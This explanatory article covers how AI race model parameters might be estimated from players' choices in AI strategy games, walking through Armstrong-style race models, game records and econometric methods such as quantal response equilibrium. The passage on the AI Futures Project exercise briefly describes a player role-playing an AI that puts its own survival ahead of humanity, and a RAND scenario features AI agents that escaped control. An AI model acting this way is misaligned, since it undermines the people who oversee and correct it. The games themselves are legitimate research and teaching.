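# Estimating the parameters of AI race models from players' choices in strategy games

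## Race models, their unknown numbers, and strategy games

A race model is a mathematical model in which competitors, usually companies or countries, choose between developing artificial intelligence (AI) faster and developing it more safely. Economists and AI researchers use race models to work out when competition leads everyone to develop AI dangerously fast, and whether a merger, a subsidy or a safety rule would help. Before using a model, they have to set its parameters, which are numbers such as how much speed a developer gains by skipping precautions, how likely a careless project is to end in disaster, and how much each competitor wants to win.

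Nobody has measured most of these numbers. The AI race is still under way, and companies and governments do not publish the chance of catastrophe they would accept to come first. Some researchers therefore look to strategy games, in which people make decisions as governments or AI companies. The players face much the same choice as the competitors in a race model. If a player gives up safety to get ahead, researchers may be able to infer the preference behind that choice.

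### A race simple enough to solve by hand

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a short model that later work on AI races still cites. Several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so more caution lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s, using the winner's own safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels don't affect this probability, because only the first AI counts.

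Teams gain more from cutting corners when the maximum µ is small, because they are then nearly level in ability and a small cut in safety can decide the race. When µ is large, teams differ so widely in ability that a small cut seldom changes who wins.

What the teams want comes in through a parameter that Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, written e. A team counts its own success as 1 and a disaster as 0. It counts a rival's success as 1 − e. At e = 0 the team does not care who builds the AI, so long as it works. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. (One could imagine teams with e above 1, who would rather see a disaster than a rival's triumph, but the paper leaves them out.)

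The teams' choice of safety level is easiest to work out when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose one of n teams lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Taking the win from a rival is worth e to it, but only if the AI works, so the expected gain is ε·s·e/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

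Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = µ/(en). This is the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

Now fix µ at 0.5, an arbitrary value, and vary only the enmity:

| Enmity e | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, three teams |
|---|---|---|
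| 1 | 75% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 33% |
| 0.15 | 0% | 0% |

With the same technology, the effect of merging three projects into two depends on how hostile the rivals are. Among bitter rivals (e = 1), the merger lowers the risk by eight percentage points, but disaster is still the most likely outcome. At e = 0.25 the merger eliminates the risk, and at e = 0.15 there is no risk even with three projects.

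Enmity can even determine whether a rule that made developers publish their capabilities would do harm or good. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for teams that know only their own capability (private knowledge) and for teams that know everyone's (public knowledge). In their formulas, with two teams and µ = 1.5, moving from private to public knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 52% when e = 1, but lowers it from 33% to 30% when e = 0.5. The effect also depends on "decisiveness", roughly how surely a small lead decides the race. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* later showed that public knowledge is the more dangerous condition only when decisiveness is high.

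### How later models set up the choice

Each team in this race chooses once, so questions about watching and reacting to a rival don't arise, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin*. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, instead spread the race over W rounds, and in each round a developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE. A SAFE developer pays a cost c and moves at speed 1. An UNSAFE developer pays nothing and moves at a speed s greater than 1 (s is a speed here, not a safety level), so it finishes in W/s rounds. Developers share a modest benefit b in every round, and the first to finish takes a much larger prize B.

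A developer who plays UNSAFE runs two risks. In each round of UNSAFE play, others find out about the unsafe work with probability p_fo, and the developer then earns nothing from that round. A setback can also wipe out everything the developer has earned. Its probability is p_r for a developer who always plays UNSAFE, and proportionally lower for one who plays UNSAFE only some of the time.

When the prize is much larger than the round-by-round benefits, the outcome depends on two thresholds for p_r. If p_r is above 1 − 1/s, developers as a group do better when all of them play SAFE. But Han and colleagues let their simulated developers copy whoever earns more, and in that population safe play prevails only if p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s). With a speed advantage of s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. When p_r is between the two, developers race even though they would all be better off if none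 did.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) replaced the either-or choice with a choice of how to divide resources. Firms compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed humans across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. If more firms share the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. According to a plain-language account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, the paper starts by assuming that firms see enormous value in being first and that AGI might end in catastrophe. The catastrophe harms a firm whether or not it took part, so above a critical market size, firms race for something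 with negative expected value.

### Which numbers could come from players

Some of these parameters describe what competitors want, and others describe machines, markets or rules.

| Model | What competitors want | What the technology allows | Who competes, and under what rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Enmity e | Spread of capability µ | Number of teams n; what teams know |
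| Han and colleagues | Value of the prize B relative to the benefit b | Speed advantage s; setback risk p_r; cost of safety c; length of the race W | Detection probability p_fo; number of developers |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Value of reaching AGI first, set against the loss from doom | How far resources buy speed or lower the risk of doom | Number of firms; resources per firm |

The prize B does not fit neatly into one group, because it is partly the money that customers will pay, which is a fact about a market, and partly how much a developer cares about coming first.

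Only the preferences in the second column could be estimated from players' choices. A player who picks the unsafe option reveals something about what she wants, mixed with what she believes. She doesn't know how often a real AI system would escape its developers' control, so her choices can't reveal it. In the game, someone else has to set that number, either through a written rule or by judgment on the day. Estimating p_r by counting disasters in the game would only recover the designers' guess.

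The prize B does not appear in either of the thresholds that Han and colleagues derived for the large-prize race, so even a perfect measurement of B would not change them. But the thresholds implicitly assume that developers are not averse to risk, because success in the model depends on average payoffs.

Modelers currently assume most of the values in the preference column. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a two-country model, sets the value of winning at 1 and measures the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence relative to that. It also assumes that a country that races and wins has an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

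Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) is unusually open about the sources of its inputs, labelling each as assumed, fitted or borrowed from a scenario. Its model has three companies, 18 months of full-speed development and a 75% chance of catastrophe over those months, all taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The paper assumes that the prize share, the weight of the commercial prize in what the companies are playing for, is one half.

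Gan worked backward from an assumed choice to set contest sensitivity, which is how strongly an earlier arrival improves a company's odds of the prize. Gan supposed that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, then solved for the sensitivity that would make them choose that share. This is calibration, which means setting a model's parameters so that the model agrees with data, but here an assumption takes the place of data. Gan says that the numbers describe a scenario and do not estimate anyone's real risk. Contest sensitivity is not a preference, but the same method would work for a preference if it started from a choice that somebody actually made.

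### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

People who call a company or a government "reckless" may mean quite different things by it.

The *value of winning* is how much better an actor thinks it is to win the race than to lose it. Enmity is the value of winning on a scale where the team's own success counts as 1 and disaster as 0.

*Risk tolerance* is how large a chance of disaster an actor accepts for a given gain. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that is certain to lose to a safe rival values that outcome at 1 − e. Certain victory with a probability p of disaster is worth 1 − p, so the team prefers it whenever p is below e. The number e therefore measures both how much the team minds losing to a rival and how much risk it will accept, but only because of how they chose the scale. If winning is instead worth 1, losing 0 and disaster −C, the team will accept any p below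 1/(1 + C), which is 50% if C is 1 and 10% if C is 9. Teams with these two values of C put the same value on winning and differ only in how bad they think disaster would be.

Other models derive risk tolerance from profits. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends all profits. A firm that expects its rival to stop keeps developing as long as the next step's percentage increase in profits exceeds its chance of causing a disaster. For 2% more profit, the firm will accept a risk of up to about 2%. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms are risk-neutral. Real people often are not, so Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, measured participants' attitudes to gambles in a separate task before the race.

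The *safety-speed trade-off* is how much safety an actor gives up for a given gain in speed. Of the three, it comes closest to being directly observable in play, but it also depends most on circumstances. For example, with µ and e both at 0.5, a team in the Armstrong race chooses a safety level of 0.5 against one rival and 0.33 against two, even though its preferences are the same in both races.

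### Choices made in role

The term "strategy game" covers wargames and tabletop exercises, such as Intelligence Rising, in which teams represent governments and AI companies. A session is one complete play of a game by one group. A facilitator runs the session and decides the outcomes of the players' actions.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session with twelve players, among them former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within about an hour, the team playing the United States decided to block all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Both teams believed that reaching AGI first would give them unimaginable power. The export ban might reveal something about how much the players valued winning, since they chose it themselves. The odds of invasion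 can't be used to infer the players' preferences, because the moderator supplied them.

If the exercise had instead been the Armstrong race, with two teams and µ set to 0.5 in the rules, and both teams had settled on a safety level of 0.5, we could infer their enmity directly. Rearranging the formula gives e = µ/(sn), so they would have played as if their enmity were 0.5. In a real session, players impose export bans and give speeches rather than choose values of s. They are former officials and researchers standing in for the heads of governments and companies, and they don't face the consequences of a real race. Can choices made under those conditions still supply the value of winning, the risk tolerance or the safety-speed trade-off that a race model needs?

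## What AI strategy games record

Whether we can estimate a race model's parameters from a strategy game depends first on what someone recorded. Even in the imagined Armstrong session, the safety level alone would not have been enough to estimate enmity, because the same level would have implied an enmity of 0.33 if there had been three teams instead of two.

### What one recorded choice needs

To infer a preference from a choice, an analyst needs a record of five things:

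1. The options. A company that refuses a ten-year pause might have accepted a six-month one, so the record has to include what the player turned down.
2. What the player knew. In the Armstrong race, teams with the same enmity choose different safety levels depending on whether they can see their rivals' capability.
3. What the player believed about the risk of disaster and about what rivals would do.
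4. The choice itself, in a form that matches something in the model, such as a share of resources or a yes or no.
5. Who made it. A team's decision may really be the decision of its most persuasive member, and five choices by one person are weaker evidence about people in general than one choice each by five.

Estimates of a team's risk tolerance depend heavily on the third item. Suppose a team wins by deploying its AI, when waiting would have meant losing to a safe rival. On the earlier scale, where disaster is worth −C, the team's C is at most 9 if it believed the risk of disaster was 10%, but at most 1 if it believed the risk was 50%. If the log records only that the team deployed, researchers can't tell which limit applies.

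### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising looks more like a race model than any other game with published findings. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and what its facilitators learned. Two teams play governments (the United States and China), and two play technology companies such as Alphabet or Tencent. All four work towards "radically transformative AI", the game's name for systems at roughly the level of AGI.

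Each turn covers about two years. Every team commits to its moves without seeing the others', and the facilitator then works out all the results together. A team divides its research effort across a chart of possible capability and safety advances. It also takes up to two policy actions, which it can phrase however it likes. A team may keep either part of its move secret, in which case the facilitator resolves that part in private.

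The research allocation would be the most useful part of the record to a modeler, because it shows how a team divides a scarce resource between capability and safety, much as firms do in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If a team put 80% of its effort into capability and 20% into safety, an analyst could compare that split with the model's prediction.

Policy actions are much harder to use. In one example, Tencent funds university scholarships and recruits through its video games. The players had no menu of alternatives, so nobody can tell what they considered and rejected. Their choice also depends on how they expect the facilitator to rule. If the US team tries to nationalise a company, for instance, the facilitator may first make the team pass a check that represents opposition in Congress. Facilitators varied somewhat in how they handled nationalisation and in how they decided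 whether an advanced AI system was safe.

Three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play in all. Usually 8 to 12 people took part, most often in teams of two or three, though five games at conferences were larger. The organisers encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, but have forms for only 17 of the 43. The form covers the date, the group, any changes to the rules, a narrative of the main events and a ranking of eleven themes, such as espionage and competition for research talent. Nothing in the paper's description of the form suggests that it included each turn's research allocations or what the players expected to happen. (The online version ran on Google Slides and Discord, so some allocations may survive in old files, but the paper does not draw on them.)

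The findings come from the facilitators' memories, so the paper gives most frequencies as words such as "often" and "usually". Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated the games, gave each of the three facilitators a summary of their own forms. Each then listed answers to three broad questions, including one about recurring storylines, strategies and player behaviours, and the group sorted the answers into clusters. The facilitators had also helped to design the game and had shared lessons with each other for years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their reflections are therefore not fully independent.

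The facilitators recall that companies tended to put speed ahead of safety. In the executive summary of a 2024 preprint, Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Companies that were fully committed to building radically transformative AI put most of their research effort into capability, then rushed to do the missing safety work just before deployment. Some tried to get governments to pay for it. Players representing China's government tended to take safety more seriously than those representing companies.

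That shows the direction of the trade-off but not its size. "Most" of a team's research effort could be 55% or 95%, and the paper does not record how much of a lead the team thought it would gain.

Two decisions in the game are closer to the choices in a race model. The first comes when a team is ready to deploy its most advanced system. In almost all games, the facilitator offered the team the option to delay for safety reasons. No team took it, although many players knew the safety concerns well.

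The teams' decisions not to delay do not show how much risk they would tolerate, because the paper does not report how much risk each team thought it was running. A team that expected a 5% chance of disaster would be recorded the same way as one that expected 60%. Several teams also often reached the final technology on the last turn, when waiting may have meant ending the game without a win. And because every team chose the same way, an analyst cannot identify the level of risk at which teams begin to hold back, which is needed to estimate how much risk they considered too much. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also recall games in which players paused development before reaching AGI, and these games often ended better.

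The second decision is whether to comply with a treaty. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply or try to defect. The facilitator also indicated how easy defection would be, given the effort that had gone into verification. The party's decision is very close to the choice between SAFE and UNSAFE in Han and colleagues' model.

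At least one party usually defected, but this can happen even when most parties keep their word. If four parties each defected independently with a probability of 30%, at least one would defect in 76% of games. To estimate how tempting defection was, an analyst would need every party's answer, including those of the parties that complied, and what each party expected the others to do, but the paper reports neither.

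### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has run far more sessions. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, participants usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President in a crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. A session lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 participants, with a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor. The group hears a briefing, discusses courses of action prepared by its fictional staff, and recommends one to the President. Then the crisis takes a turn, usually for the worse, and the group repeats the process.

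In RAND's game, nobody plays China or a rival company, so players don't race against a live opponent. One advantage for estimation is that RAND can present every group with the same rival, whereas a team in Intelligence Rising may cut safety because its rival happened to be aggressive. In practice, though, Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion.

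The number of runs differs by scenario:

- Robot Insurgency, in which AI agents that nobody controls turn out to be behind a huge cyberattack, had four runs with 50 participants in total.
- Two Moonshots, about a US-China race to AGI, had six runs.
- Viral Uplift, about an AI-designed virus, had ten runs with 119 participants, according to Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*.

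RAND's Rich Girven has counted 52 runs across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of player time, and the web page for RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* gives a total in the hundreds. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members.

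RAND mostly publishes group themes from these games. In the Robot Insurgency runs, dedicated notetakers listened for the issues participants were struggling with and the capabilities and plans they wished they had. Analysts then compared the notes across runs. For example, according to the resulting report, participants "in all exercises" wanted international cooperation, and those in two exercises discussed how the public would react. The report does not include what each of the four groups recommended to the President, or which participants disagreed. The takeaways from Viral Uplift are also issues, capabilities and plans. Recording one vote per participant would have produced 119 choices. The notetakers' files may well contain more than the reports do.

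The Robot Insurgency report shows how much beliefs affect choices. In the first turn, participants did not know who was behind the cyberattack. If it was China, they favoured an assertive response to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to contain it. With the same preferences, they would make opposite choices depending on whom they suspected, so an analyst who saw only the choice might mistake a difference in suspicion for a difference in hostility towards China.

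Two Moonshots is the scenario closest to a race model. Participants learn that China is spending $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. Then a US company announces that it has crossed what it regards as the threshold for AGI, and asks the government for support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that participants who played down threats to humanity relative to the threat of falling behind wanted to speed up US progress or counter China's. Those who stressed safety risks were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China.

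This is nearly the right kind of evidence because it links participants' views of the risk to their choices. But the takeaways don't give the number of people on each side, and a participant who "stressed safety risks" might think catastrophe is likely, or might think it no more likely than others do but care more about avoiding it. In a race model, the first is a belief and the second is a preference. An analyst could distinguish them only if someone had asked each participant how probable they thought catastrophe was.

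### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project, whose worked example supplied some of Gan's inputs, also runs a tabletop exercise. The group developed it alongside *AI 2027*, its scenario of very rapid AI progress, and has run it more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page. A session takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. Play starts in April 2027, when a US company has just built an AI that outperforms human programmers and China has stolen a copy.

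A later version starts in January 2028, and its roles include the US government, China, the press and public, and the AIs. The event page for the *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* of the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance lists a leading company's management and its safety team as separate roles. Players do what they think their character would realistically do. The facilitator plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain.

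Splitting a company between two players could help with estimation, because they would then argue openly about the trade-off between safety and speed. But the group's own summary of results lists only typical endings. Most sessions end with superintelligence, cyberattacks always occur, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few sessions escalate to a world war. The summary doesn't link any ending to a particular player's decision.

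Steven Adler, an AI researcher, has described a session he took part in. About a dozen people sat around a table, including players in the roles of US President and chief of staff, and one man who represented the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round represented a few months. Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice to determine its values. He rolled an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity.

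A player's account like this can include what the player knew and was trying to achieve, which a facilitator's notes rarely include, but it covers only one seat out of a dozen. In Adler's case, the dice also determined the preference before play began, so his later choices could show only how well he followed it. The race models described earlier have no competitor that corresponds to the AI itself.

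### How the records compare

The table sets the published material on each game against the five items. For RAND it uses Robot Insurgency.

| Needed for one choice | Intelligence Rising | RAND's Robot Insurgency | AI Futures Project exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Clear for deployment and treaties; open-ended for policy actions | Prepared courses of action, but no list of them | Open-ended |
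| What the player knew | Rules and general setting only | Yes, in outline: one shared briefing per turn | Starting situation only |
| Beliefs about risk and rivals | No | As themes of group discussion | No |
| The choice | As recurring patterns | As group themes | As typical endings |
| Who made it | Kind of team | "Participants", with attendance by job category | Roles only, apart from Adler's account |

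No game has a complete column, and none records individual players' beliefs. The organisers were not trying to measure anyone's preferences. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give Intelligence Rising two purposes, exploring possible futures and raising awareness of catastrophic risk, and they class it as mainly a teaching game. According to the *Intelligence Rising* page of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, the design should also let decision-makers stress-test their assumptions. At RAND, Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness", though he also calls the accumulated runs a growing empirical base. The AI Futures Project values its exercise for informing its own thinking and that of its participants.

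Designing games for these purposes makes them less suitable for measurement. The designers of Intelligence Rising deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected it to be, so that players would feel how quickly things might move. This is sensible in a lesson, but a player who cuts safety may be reacting to the accelerated pace, and an analyst would have to allow for that before applying the result to a real company. Free-form actions let players surprise the organisers, which is much of the point of exploring, but they also mean that two groups seldom face the same choice.

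Facilitators could keep a better record using the same games. When a team in Intelligence Rising is about to deploy a system, the facilitator could ask each player to write down how likely the system is to cause a catastrophe, and how likely a rival is to deploy first if the team waits. The facilitator would file the answers with the team's decision and the names of its members. This would take a couple of minutes. The questions might make some players more cautious, so it would be worth leaving them out of some sessions to check.

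## How choices are turned into parameter values

Even with a full record of a session, an analyst needs a way to turn a choice such as "this team deployed" into a number that a race model can use. The standard approach is to write a formula for what each option is worth to the player, with the unknown preference as a variable, and then find the values of that variable that would make the choice sensible. An invented race, simple enough to work through by hand, shows what this approach can do and where it fails.

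### What a single choice reveals

A team chooses between Safe and Unsafe. Safe wins the race with probability 0.3 and never causes a disaster. Unsafe causes a disaster with probability q, which the rules set at 0.2, and wins with probability 0.6 if no disaster occurs. The team values winning at V, losing at 0 and disaster at −D.

On average, the two options are worth:

- Safe: 0.3V
- Unsafe: 0.8 × 0.6V − 0.2D, which is 0.48V − 0.2D

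Unsafe is the better choice if 0.18V is more than 0.2D, which means D/V is below 0.9. So when a team picks Unsafe, we learn only that D/V is below 0.9. It could be 0.8 or 0.01.

Even this limit holds only if the team believed the rules. If the players thought the risk was only 5%, Unsafe was worth 0.57V − 0.05D to them, and their choice shows only that D/V is below 5.4. In general, the limit is 0.3/q − 0.6, where q is the risk the players assumed.

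More choices can narrow the range. A team that plays Unsafe at q = 0.2 and Safe at q = 0.25 has a D/V between 0.6 and 0.9, and smaller steps in q would narrow it further. However, people do not always choose consistently. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, gave people ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, with the odds improving at each step. Most had a recognisable switching point, but one participant switched between the lotteries five times. No preference explains that pattern exactly, so the method must allow for some error.

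### Adding choice noise

Players misread the rules, get tired, or give in to a persuasive teammate. Choice noise is the part of their choices that the model's payoffs do not explain. Economists usually allow for it with the logit rule:

P(Unsafe) = 1/(1 + exp(−k × payoff difference))

The payoff difference is the payoff from Unsafe minus the payoff from Safe. The number k measures how closely choices follow payoffs. At k = 0, players choose each option with equal probability, and at a very large k they almost always choose the one with the higher payoff. In between, they make mistakes less often the more payoff they would lose.

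With V set to 1, the payoff difference is 0.18 − 0.2 × D/V. If 7 out of 10 teams choose Unsafe, inverting the logit rule gives a payoff difference of ln(0.7/0.3)/k, or about 0.847/k. Equating the two expressions gives D/V = 0.9 − 4.24/k.

| Assumed k | D/V if 7 of 10 teams choose Unsafe |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.69 |

At k = 5 these are people who hardly mind a disaster more than an ordinary defeat. At k = 20 disaster is about two-thirds as bad for them as winning is good. The ten choices can't tell us which k is right, so an analyst who picks k for convenience has more or less picked the answer. (Below k = 4.7, D/V comes out negative, which would mean that the teams preferred disaster to losing.)

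A second decision at a different risk solves this problem. Suppose that the teams also face q = 0.1, and that 85% of them choose Unsafe there. The payoff difference is now 0.24 − 0.1 × D/V, and ln(0.85/0.15) is about 1.735, so there are two equations:

- k × (0.18 − 0.2 × D/V) = 0.847
- k × (0.24 − 0.1 × D/V) = 1.735

Only one pair of values satisfies both: D/V is about 0.42 and k is about 8.7. These estimates depend on how far the teams moved when the risk halved.

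This result can be converted into other quantities that race models use. A team with a D/V of 0.42 is indifferent between the two options when q is 0.3/(0.6 + 0.42), or about 30%. This is its risk tolerance for a gamble that doubles its chance of winning if nothing goes wrong. On the scale of Armstrong and colleagues, where enmity e equals 1/(1 + D/V), the team's enmity is about 0.7.

The method fails if all players make the same choice, as teams did with the deployment decision in Intelligence Rising. If all ten teams had chosen Unsafe, any D/V below 0.9 would fit, and the fit would keep improving however large k became.

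### Different preferences behind the same choices

The problems so far have come from too little data, but others would remain even with data from a million teams. A parameter is identified if unlimited data of the same kind could determine its value, and in the invented race parameters often are not identified.

In the mildest case, only ratios can be recovered. Multiplying V and D by ten and dividing k by ten leaves the logit rule's probabilities unchanged. An estimated ratio of 0.42 could therefore come from a team that desperately wants to win or from one that is relaxed about disaster. This isn't a problem for many race models, because they need only the ratio.

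Players' beliefs about the risks are a much more serious problem. Suppose players believed every risk was half what the rules said, perhaps because they doubted that a facilitator would let a disaster ruin the session. They would then have acted on risks of 10% and 5% where the rules said 20% and 10%. The same data, 70% Unsafe and 85% Unsafe, would give a D/V of about 1.43, more than three times the earlier value.

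The estimate of k stays at 8.7, and the two accounts fit equally well, because the payoff difference is 0.3 − q × (0.6 + D/V) and the risk q appears only as a multiplier of the bracket. Halving the risk that players perceive and doubling the bracket, from 1.015 to 2.03, leaves every prediction unchanged. Adding more teams or more levels of risk would therefore not distinguish the two accounts.

The confusion is harmless within the game, because both kinds of player switch to Safe when the rules state a risk of about 30%. It matters when a modeler applies that figure outside the game, because players who believed the rules would accept a real risk of 30% to double their chance of winning, while players who halved the stated risk would accept only 15%. More generally, Manski (2004) notes in *Measuring Expectations* that observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations.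 Economists commonly deal with this by assuming particular expectations, which in the invented race would mean assuming that everyone believed the facilitator.

When there are only three outcomes (winning, losing and disaster), D/V already includes aversion to risk. A team might have a high D/V because it thinks disaster is terrible or because it dislikes gambling, and its choices would look the same either way. To separate the two, researchers need to offer prizes of several sizes, usually sums of money. Economists then describe a player by a number r, which is 0 for someone who cares only about average winnings and higher for someone who avoids risk.

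Estimates of risk aversion, r, can be confounded with choice noise. Take a choice between a sure £4 and an even chance of £10 or £1. A common formula for the value of a sum x is x^(1−r)/(1−r). With this formula in the logit rule and k = 5, the predicted share of players who take the sure £4 is 82% at r = 2, 65% at r = 5 and 57% at r = 10. Over these values, the share taking the safe option falls as risk aversion rises, because a high r squeezes the values of the options close together and noise then has more influence on the choice. An observed share of 65% would fit both r = 5 and r = 0.78.

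*Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2018) shows that the standard models can go wrong in this way when economists apply them to risk, and warns that the estimates may be biased. Goeree and colleagues avoid the squeezing by rescaling, so that the worst outcome in the game always counts as 0 and the best as 1. In the £4 example, the sure money then becomes more attractive each time r rises, as it should.

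A team's choice also depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Suppose there is one rival, two teams making the same choice have equal chances of winning, and a Safe team beats an Unsafe one 20% of the time. This example ignores disasters caused by the rival. A team that expects its rival to play Unsafe with a probability of two-thirds then has the original winning chances of 0.3 if it plays Safe and 0.6 if it plays Unsafe. If k is 10 and 70% of teams choose Unsafe, the estimate of D/V is 0.28 if they all expected a Safe rival and 0.58 if they all expected an Unsafe one.

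### Quantal response equilibrium

An analyst who never asked players what they expected their rivals to do can assume those expectations instead. The best-known such assumption is quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995. In a QRE, all players make mistakes and correctly anticipate how often the others will make them. In the logit version, each player follows the logit rule, with beliefs that match the rivals' actual behavior. As the noise approaches zero, a QRE approaches a Nash equilibrium.

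In the two-team race, if 70% of teams play Unsafe, then in a QRE every team expects its rival to play Unsafe 70% of the time. The payoff difference becomes 0.182 − 0.2 × D/V, and at k = 10 the estimate of D/V is 0.49. The analyst gets a single estimate instead of a range from 0.28 to 0.58, without asking players what they expect their rivals to do.

This assumption is reasonable for people who have played the same game fifty times, but much less so for officials who attend one session and have never seen another team make the decision. For games that people play only once, Goeree and colleagues themselves point to a different kind of model, in which players reason about each other step by step.

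A well-known objection to QRE as a scientific claim is also that, if the analyst is free to choose the shape of the errors, it can fit any pattern of behavior in which players use every option at least occasionally. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved this in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* for any game with a finite number of players and options, even if the errors average zero and are independent of each other.

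A version of the construction in their proof works for the invented race. Suppose players have a D/V of 3, which makes Unsafe worth 0.42 less to them than Safe. Suppose also that 70% of the time a player overrates Unsafe by 0.5, and 30% of the time she underrates it by about 1.17, so her errors average zero. Because 0.5 is more than 0.42, 70% of players choose Unsafe, exactly as in the data. Errors that average zero could also produce this 70% for a D/V of 30.

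The logit rule blocks this trick by fixing the shape of the errors in advance. It can then exclude many outcomes in games with three or more options per player, but Haile and colleagues warn that it may exclude few in a symmetric game with two options, such as the invented race. They suggest simulating the range of outcomes that the chosen version of QRE allows in the game being studied, to see whether it could have fit poorly.

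Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, accepted that the errors need restrictions and proposed a version of QRE that starts from how choice probabilities respond to payoffs. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) tested QRE on a series of laboratory games without assuming a shape for the error distribution. It rejected QRE for the players taken together, but could not reject this kind of noisy responding for over half of them individually. This is a reason to be wary of pooling all the teams in a strategy game to estimate a single D/V. Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024) continue the work on such tests in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*.

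Testing a race model requires at least one decision that was not used to fit it. Fitting two unknowns to two decisions will usually produce a perfect fit, whether or not the model is right. But a D/V of 0.42 and a k of 8.7 also imply that about 49% of teams will choose Unsafe in a third decision, where q = 0.3. If 70% of them do, the model is wrong somewhere.

### Estimating from regret

*A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (Nisan and Noti, 2017) infers players' preferences without assuming equilibrium. Its method uses a player's regret, which is the gap between what she earned and what she would have earned by sticking to the single best option throughout, given what the other players actually did. The analyst doesn't know one of her payoffs, so the method calculates her regret for each value that payoff might have. The estimate is the average of these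 candidate values, each weighted by exp(−λ × regret), which gives less weight to values that imply more regret. The parameter λ sets how strongly players are assumed to avoid regret.

One of Nisan and Noti's examples comes from an experiment by Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura, in which people played a two-player game 200 times. A player who chose Up got x points if her opponent chose Left and nothing if he chose Right. Choosing Down gave her 9 or 10 points. Nisan and Noti treated x as unknown and tried to estimate it from how often the players made each choice.

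Assuming a Nash equilibrium gave an estimate of 13.7. The whole number with the lowest regret was 13, but the player's regret would have been large at values above 13 and small at values below it, so lower values are more plausible. Weighting values by regret, with λ set to 3, gave an estimate of 10.2, compared with a true value of 10.

Nisan and Noti repeated this for every payoff in 108 sessions of 12 such games. The root-mean-square error, which weights large errors heavily, was about 2.3 points for their method and 3.4 for the Nash method. They also tested their method on an experiment in which five people bid against each other for advertising slots 1,500 times. Under GSP, a common auction rule, the error was 5.1 for their method and almost 10 for two equilibrium-based methods. This is unusually good evidence because the players were real people and the true parameter values were known.

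Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, turned QRE and three other theories of imperfect play into estimation methods. On the same 108 sessions, QRE had an error of 2.8, better than Nash but worse than quantal regret. It came within three points of the truth slightly more often than quantal regret did, but some of its other estimates were far off. Noti also found that theories that had predicted players' choices about equally well in earlier work differed as estimation methods. So a theory that predicts choices well may still estimate payoffs poorly.

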